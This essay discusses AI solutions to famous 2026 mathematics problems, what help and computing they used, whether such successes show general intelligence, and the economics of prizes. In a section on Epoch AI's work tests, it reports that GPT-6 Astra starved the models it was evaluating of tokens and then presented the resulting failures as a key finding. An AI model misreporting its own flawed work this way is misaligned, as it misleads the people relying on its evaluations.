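Thom asked OpenAI a similar question, because he and his colleagues had discussed their field with ChatGPT before the non-sofic result came out. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge, the company told him about direct access to chats but not about training. Thom objected that removing a name from a conversation does not remove the mathematical idea. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the central issue as whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished work.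 Testers have the same problem, because questions they type into a commercial model may no longer be secret, depending on the terms of service.

### How help changes the conclusion

Each kind of help leaves a different ability in doubt, and each needs a different check.

| Help the model had | What its success doesn't show | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| A published solution | That it can solve the problem | Test it without the web, on problems solved after its training ended |
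| A published strategy | That it can find a strategy | Ask whether specialists who knew the strategy had got stuck |
| Guidance from people | That it can choose a direction | Run it again with only the problem statement |
| A very large budget | That an ordinary attempt would succeed | Repeat the run with smaller budgets and report how often it works |

For Navier–Stokes, the second check favours the model, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed to make the force smooth. Nobody outside OpenAI can carry out the last two checks while the model remains private. The proof is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's researchers, with this model and millions of dollars of computing, could complete a difficult published programme. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do given the problem statement and an ordinary budget. Similarly, Alpöge's guidance means the Riemann proof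 is evidence about an expert working with Claude, not about Claude alone.

These distinctions don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. They also matter little to a mathematician deciding whether to use a model, if they can supply the same guidance and pay for the same computing. The mathematician may even prefer a model that finds an old solution in minutes to one that spends hours proving the result again. Help also does little harm to a comparison between models if all of them receive the same amount, but if they can all look up the solution, the comparison tests how well they search.

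## What the problems solved in 2026 show about mathematical capability

In July 2026 Epoch AI described AI's results so far as an "existence proof". They showed that AI could make important contributions to research mathematics, but not how often. By December enough problems had been solved to say more. Three of them, from May, July and October, required quite different abilities.

### The unit distance conjecture

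The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a large square grid, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, so *n* points give almost 2*n* pairs. More pairs are 5 units apart. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², most grid points have 12 others at that distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of five gives nearly 6*n* pairs at distance 1.

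Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs. In 1946 Erdős used such numbers to get about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by finding arrangements of *n* points with more pairs at distance 1 than the conjecture allows. Nine mathematicians simplified its argument, and their version gives *n* an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*). The gain is so small that *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2. But the conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so any fixed gain in the exponent refutes it.

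Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1, so the grid is a number system. Erdős used more and more primes within this one system, whereas the model fixed the set of primes and used an infinite sequence of larger systems, whose numbers form grids in more and more dimensions. Many pairs of points in these grids differ by exactly one unit in every coordinate, so they are one unit apart when projected onto the plane. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that suitable sequences exist.

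Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people had missed this because any single number system gives essentially the same count as Erdős's grid, so someone who tried a few would have seen no reason to try a whole sequence. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had considered letting the size grow, but found it hard to keep any intuition about what would happen.

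According to Thomas Bloom, a human solver would have needed a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove something Erdős believed, faith in other number systems, and a good knowledge of the theory behind them. Few people had all of these. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a team with the same expertise as the nine would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one a month earlier. She may be overestimating such a team, since Tsimerman warns that finished proofs always look obvious. Still, the result is better evidence of wide knowledge and patience than of an ability that mathematicians lack.

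### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use only polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length, such as three numbers into three others. The Jacobian determinant of such a rule measures how it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the rule always gives different results for different points that are close enough together. The conjecture is that the rule then also gives different results for points far apart, and that another polynomial rule reverses it.

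In July Levent Alpöge announced a rule that breaks the conjecture for three numbers:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
 y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The rule's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the rule sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the rule. By the day after the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had confirmed the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker unrelated to Lean.

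Checking the rule takes minutes, but finding it by trial and error would have been close to hopeless. The determinant of a rule of this degree is constant only if roughly 1,300 of its coefficients are zero, and three polynomials of degree seven have just 360 coefficients to adjust.

Terence Tao gives a better explanation in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Different pairs can have the same product. For example, the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) arises in three ways, because any of its factors can be the linear one. But if the linear factor's root differs from both of the quadratic's roots, a small change to the pair can't swap that root with one of the others, so nearby pairs always have different products. The conjecture rules out this combination of properties.

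These pairs of polynomials have five coefficients in total, but the counterexample needs three free numbers, so Tao imposes two conditions on the pairs. With the right conditions, the remaining pairs correspond exactly to ordinary three-dimensional space. He can verify this by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

Mathematicians worked out this explanation after the announcement, and the formula alone doesn't show whether Claude found it the same way. It does show that Claude can find one very special object among a vast number of useless ones. The conjecture for two numbers is still open.

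### The local smoothing conjecture

A wave that starts on the surface of a sphere and travels inwards becomes extremely concentrated at the centre for an instant, then spreads out again. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured a precise form of the idea that strong focusing is always brief, so a wave's average concentration over a period of time is much lower than its peak. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the conjecture for two dimensions in 2019.

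On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof of Sogge's conjecture for every dimension, as 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) recounts. The proof also settled Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, two well-known problems that follow from Sogge's. The Kakeya conjecture says that a set containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume. It is connected to Sogge's conjecture because a wave is a sum of narrow beams, and a set of lower dimension would let too many beams overlap for too long. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

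This argument had to cover every possible wave in every dimension, rather than exhibit an object. Its main step was to introduce an auxiliary partial differential equation, which serves only as a tool in the proof. Lean confirmed the proof, but it can't check 爱范儿's claim that the equation is novel.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the local smoothing proof on 26 October, along with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which yes-or-no choices must satisfy a list of short conditions. According to it, the time that any method needs for the worst puzzles grows by at least some fixed percentage with each extra choice. The model proved that no such percentage exists. This doesn't answer P versus NP, because the time a method needs can grow more slowly than every fixed percentage but still faster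 than any fixed power of the number of choices. Computer scientists had believed the hypothesis for nearly 30 years, so the model had to argue against the consensus, as it did with unit distances.

### Counting the 100 most-discussed problems

Three cases chosen for their fame can't show how AI does on important problems generally. In December 2026 Binder tried to measure this. He used zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature, to rank open problems by how often papers mention them in titles and abstracts. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, in 1984 and 2008.

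| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Share of the group solved since May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 32% |

The share of problems solved does not fall towards the top of the table, as it would if AI were solving only the neglected ones. The 50% and 20% figures are less meaningful than they look, because if every problem had the same chance of being solved, about a third, luck alone would produce five or more solutions in the top ten nearly one time in five.

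Before 2026, people solved about 1% of these problems a year. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) used a different method and got a similar result. It estimated that half of the conjectures it took from Wikipedia are solved within about 100 years, which works out to 0.7% a year. At either rate, people would have solved fewer than one of the top 100 problems in six months.

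The count also suggests that AI is not mainly good at counterexamples. In August the mathematician Timothy Gowers had already doubted that it was, because models could prove difficult statements too (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, 2026). In the top 300, explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people obtained over the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up a third in both groups. The difference in explicit counterexamples is not meaningful, since at the old rate a decade provides only 30 to 40 human results. But if AI depended on counterexamples, they would make up a far larger share of its results.

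### What mentions in papers leave out

Counting mentions favours problems with names, because a text search will rarely find a question known only as number 4.7 in a survey, however much specialists care about it. It also favours problems in large fields, which publish more papers. A paper that assumes the Riemann hypothesis counts as much as one that tries to prove it, so the ranking partly measures how useful an answer would be, which isn't the same as how hard it is to find.

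Related problems can also inflate the count, since a single proof counts three times if local smoothing, Kakeya and Stein's conjecture are all on the list. The historical comparison may also be unfair to people, because a problem that somebody solves soon after it appears never gets many mentions. The list then contains mostly problems that people had already failed to solve, which makes the human rate look lower than it was. AI Impacts warns of a similar bias in its own data.

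These faults could easily change the figure of 32, but they could account for the whole speed-up only if they had inflated it about fiftyfold. If overlapping problems halved the count to 16, that would still be four times the previous record for a whole year.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by combining language models' judgments about which of two problems is more important. ProofAtlas describes the ranking as a model-based assessment, not a consensus of experts. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's release of 372 results in October included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500. ProofAtlas also marks 243 entries as open with some cases solved, so counting only solved and unsolved problems misses a lot of partial progress.

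A deeper problem with using either count to measure ability is that it may partly reflect how much attention the problems received. Daniel Litt said after the unit distance result that in some fields, including his own, so few people work on each problem that lack of attention slows progress on all of them. AI companies have run models on entire lists of problems, giving thousands of them more attention than they had received in years. Some of the 32 solutions may reflect that extra attention more than any superiority over the people who had tried. The count is good evidence that mathematics is progressing much faster, but weaker evidence of how a model compares with a specialist who spends the same effort on the same problem.

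### Known techniques and new theory

Epoch AI wrote in July that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques. It said that developing new theory from scratch to solve a problem would be a significant step for AI, and that only an analysis of the finished solutions could show whether this had happened.

The unit distance disproof fits the July description well. Gowers, another of the nine who wrote about the disproof, proposes a way to make the description more exact. He imagines giving an expert a series of hints and measures a proof's difficulty by roughly 2*k* + *t*, where *k* is the length of the hints in binary digits and *t* is the time the expert then needs to complete the proof. A hint that is useful for many problems, such as "look for a counterexample", has a shorter code than a surprising one.

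He thinks a few hints would have taken an expert most of the way to solving the unit distance problem: to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. He guesses that Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem about the number of different distances between points would have needed far more hints. Their proof brought unexpected tools into the subject, which other mathematicians used to solve many other problems.

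Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had *proved* Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to require a major new idea. By that reasoning, the local smoothing proof in October should have worried him more, because it is a general proof of a central conjecture and its main step is a new tool.

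The October release contains evidence on both sides. Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used a favourite trick of his, which replaces a curved space with an object from another branch of mathematics. But in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he is stunned. Applying a known technique where its inventor hadn't thought to use it takes more than recall. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the 372 papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians have yet to understand.

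Claude also suggested the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof. AI therefore no longer only applies known techniques, at least if an original tool inside a proof counts as something new. Whether AI has created new theory, meaning a set of concepts that helps with problems other than the one that prompted it, is still undecided. Mathematicians had had the local smoothing proof for only about five weeks when Binder published his count. The case that AI has created new theory will be much stronger if they use the proof's auxiliary equation elsewhere, as they did with Guth and Katz's tools.

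In May, Litt thought that well-known problems rarely have short, clever solutions, because most of them need new theory. Since then, AI has helped solve nearly a third of the best-known problems. Either many more problems were within reach of existing methods than he believed, or the models are now contributing some of the new theory. Mathematicians can't tell which until they have understood the proofs.

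### What a first success leaves open

A first success shows that some combination of model, people and computing power can solve a problem of that kind, but not that it usually would. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* identifies Claude Fable 5 as the model behind the Jacobian counterexample. The same model later solved none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. These results are compatible because Alpöge and Mathew chose the Jacobian question themselves, while Epoch AI's test allowed no human help.

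Binder estimates, from nine problems with usable data, that the computing for a successful solution cost $110 on average, whereas a typical paper takes about four months of a mathematician's time. Translating a solution into Lean cost more than finding it, about $940 on average over 49 problems. He estimates that the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof cost $2.7 million. He calls these estimates highly uncertain, and they exclude failed attempts.

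It is also unclear how soon the public will have access to the same capability. The unit distance result came from a model that only OpenAI could use. For less famous problems, public models may already be enough. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) half-jokingly suggests choosing an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to publicise, pasting it into Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra with a few words of encouragement, and waiting an hour or two. However, he doesn't report how often this works, and successful attempts are easier to remember than failed ones.

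Gowers expects smaller models to catch up with larger ones in about a year, as they have tended to do. The unit distance problem can't be used to test this, because its solution is now in the literature.

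## Whether solving hard problems is evidence of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses the term for an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. By that standard, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had said AGI was here. In the same paragraph, it gave the model's near-perfect score on FrontierMath.

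The reasoning that leads from a mathematical achievement to general ability has three steps:

1. People who solve famous open problems tend to be able in many other ways. They learn quickly, plan long projects and notice their own mistakes.
2. This system has solved a famous open problem.
3. Therefore this system is probably able in many other ways.

The first statement is roughly true, and a Lean proof can establish the second, but the first is about people and the conclusion is about a machine.

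### The same problem can test different things

Someone who can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head must have a good memory and strong concentration. A pocket calculator gets the same answer without either. This task is therefore a valid test of memory and concentration in people but not in calculators.

Daniel Litt made a similar argument about mathematics in an interview with Epoch AI, which was then preparing its benchmark of open problems. When a solution depends on an intermediate result, a person who has never seen that result has to guess that it might exist, then prove it or find it. A model trained on most of the literature already has it, so the same question can test reasoning in a person but mostly knowledge in a model. Litt thought that a person with the models' FrontierMath scores would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models of the time were not.

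His interviewer, Greg Burnham, had some data that fit this. Each FrontierMath problem has ratings for how much background knowledge, calculation and creativity it requires. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background or more calculation, but the creativity rating made no difference. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently, and the ratings are only people's guesses about what makes a problem hard.

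Solving a hard problem is stronger evidence that a system is broadly capable if a narrow system would have been less likely to solve it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a system is broadly capable, and that a broadly capable system would solve a certain problem 60% of the time. If a narrow system would solve it 20% of the time, a success should raise your 10% to 25%. If a narrow system would solve it only 2% of the time, a success should raise it to 77%. People who disagree about what a milestone shows largely disagree about how likely a narrow system was to reach it, and people have estimated that probability badly before.

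### Chess and Go

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might even get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

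IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips and judged them by rules its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It couldn't play draughts or discuss poetry. In 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

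Attention then moved to Go, which has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's method. George Johnson wrote in the same newspaper in 1997 that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him that such a victory might take a hundred years or more. In March 2016, 19 years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

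AlphaGo had more consequences than Deep Blue because its method worked on other problems. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, although DeepMind had to train a separate network for each. DeepMind later combined the AlphaZero algorithm with a language model in AlphaProof, which contributed to DeepMind's silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Go programs themselves stayed narrow and had unexpected weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program normally far stronger than any human. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board, a plan that a decent human player would have noticed.

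In Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Tristan Buckmaster calls the Navier–Stokes proof a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". When Epoch AI released its pilot set of open problems, it hoped that solutions would help to track research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and notice the right patterns. But it warned that mathematics, like chess and Go, might turn out to be unusually easy for AI because it is formal. The comparison with Deep Blue is limited, because Deep Blue only played chess, whereas OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, can also update customer records and organise a calendar.

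### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, tried to explain what was wrong with milestones like these in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill at a task from efficiency in learning new tasks, and argues that only the second should be called intelligence. If two people reach the same chess rating, one after 200 games and the other after 20,000, they have the same skill, but the first learned it a hundred times as efficiently.

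A simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the task is very different from anything the learner has practised. The formula divides by built-in knowledge and practice because, with enough of either, a system can reach almost any level at a fixed task without getting better at learning anything else. Deep Blue relied on built-in rules, and AlphaGo on practice games.

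Along with the paper, Chollet published a set of puzzles called ARC, which later became the basis of the ARC Prize. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player into an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. For years sceptics used Chollet's distinction to argue against language models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. He sees a large improvement both in its ability to solve tasks in new surroundings and in how efficiently it learns to do so.

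This is evidence of efficient learning, and it is much closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than a chess victory is. It is inconclusive, though, because the test counts the actions a model takes inside the game but not what it learned beforehand. A thirteen-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Under Chollet's definition, a system that needs more relevant experience to reach the same skill is less intelligent, but nobody has a good way to measure how much of a model's training is relevant to the game.

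When used to test learning, open problems have the same weakness. There is no solution to memorise, but a model may bring far more experience than any person could have. Litt said that when mathematicians meet a new kind of object, they "make friends with it" by working out examples and special cases until they have some intuition for it. He said the models of the time could read the paper that defined the object, but would need retraining to get to know it in this way. A tester could check whether this is still true by inventing a definition after a model's training has ended, then measuring how quickly the model's results improve as it works with the new object.

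### Tests on other kinds of work

The most direct way to find out whether a model can do other work is to test it on that work. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Six models attempted 11 tasks, and Epoch AI judged the output by the same criteria as an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

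In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to improve a draft.

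A score of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the job is done, because someone still has to find the mistakes. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every October task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Lean checks proofs automatically, so a mathematician who made that kind of error in a Lean proof would find out within minutes.

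However, Epoch AI's test is somewhat biased against the models. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If the testers remove each task that a model masters, the models will tend to fail the tasks that remain. The test also covers only one small organisation, whose standards may be higher than many employers need.

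Models have also done poorly when they had to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which models tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen the paper. The published technique lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's performance improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, so the figure could be quite different for another.

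*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by models with what researchers published in 2026. The models knew the literature only up to 2025. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. I would give this result less weight than the others, if only because a brilliant proposal that no human thought of would count as a miss.

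Mathematics can be checked more quickly and reliably than most other work. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, Lean can pick it out overnight, whereas somebody looking for one good business plan among 1,000 would have to read them all, and might not know which was good until years later. Fast and certain feedback also helps during training, because a developer can reward a model for millions of correct proofs without paying anyone to read them. Hong, Burnham and Bye's results fit this explanation, since the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that call for judgment.

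Litt expects AI models to remain uneven across mathematics. Mathematicians differ greatly in what they are good at, and some who are better than him overall couldn't prove his theorems as quickly as he did. He suggests thinking of a model as one more mathematician, very good at some problems and bad at others. There are only a few leading models, and they tend to solve the same problems, so together they solve a narrower range of problems than an equally strong group of people would.

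### The case for a general ability

A language model's score on one benchmark helps predict its scores on others, whereas Deep Blue's success at chess predicted nothing about other tasks. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared dozens of publicly available models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. Psychologists find that people's scores on different mental tests also tend to rise and fall together, though less strongly.

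The pattern is still visible in recent models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into an index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at launch and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate scores by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. That three-point gap is smaller than Astra's four-point lead over its predecessor on the overall index.

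Part of this correlation arises because newer models have more computing power, more data and more training on each kind of task. It therefore doesn't prove that getting better at mathematics makes a model better at anything else, though that hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict what a new model can do. A bigger problem is that the correlation covers benchmarks, most of which are easy to grade. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index, but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

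*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on judgment by measuring how well models choose experiments. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The model never writes the code, so a good score can't come from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to prevent contamination.

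They also recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coding agent and limit of 40 hours on one processor. For each task, they compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach a given score, and it cost about a thirtieth as much. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

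The models' final scores have grown much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months, so most of the recent acceleration is in how quickly they reach a good result. The tasks also have quick feedback, and the models didn't have to decide which problem was worth studying. Even so, using the last result to choose the next experiment is a large part of what researchers do, and many people would have said in 2024 that it required the judgment that models lacked.

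The range of tasks the same models can do is also hard to reconcile with the view that they are narrow. Claude Fable contributed to the Jacobian counterexample, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable's successor solved two open problems in theoretical physics. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty, according to Epoch AI. On a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra took about half as long. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, well enough that a client would accept them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially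 more of these projects than their predecessors.

One of the better arguments on this side comes from Litt, who thought that AI struggled with research mathematics for the same reasons it struggled with other valuable work: it couldn't stay with a task for months, learn new things on the job or adapt its techniques. He considered it very unlikely that mathematics requires anything beyond these abilities. He also predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem by itself within ten years, and gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance of being proved by anyone in that time. Both the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were solved before the end of 2026, though people guided the work on each. If Litt was right about the shared obstacles, these results suggest that AI is overcoming them in other fields too. But he allowed that mathematics might not need all these abilities, in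 which case AI would advance faster there than in other fields.

TasteVal supports the first interpretation, and Epoch AI's tests on its own work support the second. A weaker version of the original inference still holds under both: a general-purpose model that solves a famous problem is probably also strong at other tasks that have a clear goal and can be checked quickly. For work without these features, a model's proof of a theorem adds little to the evidence from a direct test.

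### Mistakes in both directions

Overstating what a milestone means can be expensive. After IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a project to adapt it for cancer care, then shelved the project without using it to treat patients. Today's models are far more capable and general than Watson. An organisation can still avoid the same mistake as Epoch AI did, by trying a model on the organisation's own tasks and judging the results as it would an employee's. It should also count the time people spend finding and fixing errors.

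The opposite mistake is to decide after each success that the task never required intelligence. Hofstadter may have been right about chess, but someone who says the same about Go, olympiad problems and the Riemann hypothesis has a belief that no result could change. Litt calls this a huge temptation for mathematicians, because a solution is evidence both that the AI is capable and that the problem was easy. He suggests asking whether the proof would be exciting if a person had written it. Another remedy is to write down in advance what would count as evidence, as Epoch AI did with its ratings and caveats. People who keep dismissing progress may also be unprepared for its effects. The evaluation organisation METR warns in its assessment *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting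 harder to measure.

Developers make milestones harder to interpret when they pursue problems for their fame. Litt complained that many labs were putting resources into solving some problem just to say they had solved it, and that for some labs this was mainly public relations. If a company spends millions of dollars on one well-known conjecture, or trains a model specially for problems of that type, the result is weaker evidence of what the model can do elsewhere. The AI pioneer John McCarthy made the same complaint about chess in 1997. He wrote that chess had been to AI what the fruit fly was to genetics, but that the field had developed as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

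## How a prize is meant to speed up research, and how to design one

The case for funding research on hard problems starts with the fact that whoever solves one receives only a small part of the benefit. Any number of mathematicians can use a new method without using it up, and nobody can make them pay for it once it is published. Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the economic research, that markets may supply too little of anything with these two properties.

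Suppose solving a problem costs $300,000. The solution is worth $100,000 to the person who finds it, in reputation and better jobs, and $50 to each of 10,000 other people. The total benefit is $600,000, twice the cost, but no single person gains enough to pay for the work. A sponsor who adds a little over $200,000 makes the work worthwhile for the solver.

Some spillovers come from the solution and others from the attempts, including those that fail. The most valuable is often a method that works on other problems, like the tools Guth and Katz brought to the study of distances. People may also produce software or data. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library, for example, came from a project that had not set out to prove it. A prize can also attract newcomers to a field or draw attention to a question specialists have neglected. But people who turn to the prize problem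 leave other work, so the extra attention is a gain only if the question deserved more than it was getting.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

The standard example of these spillovers is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat stated it in the 1630s and claimed to have a proof. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* gives the usual account, that deep theories rose "out of the ruins" of failed attempts to prove it.

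The best-known failure was Gabriel Lamé's, in Paris in 1847. He used complex numbers to split *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ into *n* factors, and assumed that these numbers, like whole numbers, factor into primes in only one way. This can fail in larger number systems. For example, 6 is 2 × 3, but if we also allow numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, then 6 is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. Ernst Kummer had already shown that unique factorisation can fail for Lamé's numbers too. He invented "ideal complex numbers" to restore it, and used them to prove Fermat's theorem for every exponent up to 100. Richard Dedekind and Leopold Kronecker developed his idea into what became algebraic number theory.

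However, Corry (2007) argues in *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem* that Kummer was mainly interested in higher reciprocity, a set of laws about which numbers leave the same remainder as a perfect power when divided by a prime. Kummer regarded Fermat's theorem as more of a curiosity. He published a long series of papers on reciprocity and two fairly short ones that applied his new numbers to Fermat's theorem. The new algebra came mostly from his work on reciprocity, which was also a hard problem, so a sponsor in 1840 who wanted such algebra would have done better to pay for that work.

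The proof of Fermat's theorem is a better example of a spillover. Andrew Wiles obtained it by proving a large part of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which connects two apparently unrelated kinds of mathematical object. His Abel Prize citation, quoted in Atlas Obscura, credits the proof with "opening a new era in number theory". Wiles said Fermat's equation had been his passion from an early age, so a famous problem with few uses of its own had drawn him to a much more useful one.

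### What the Wolfskehl Prize added

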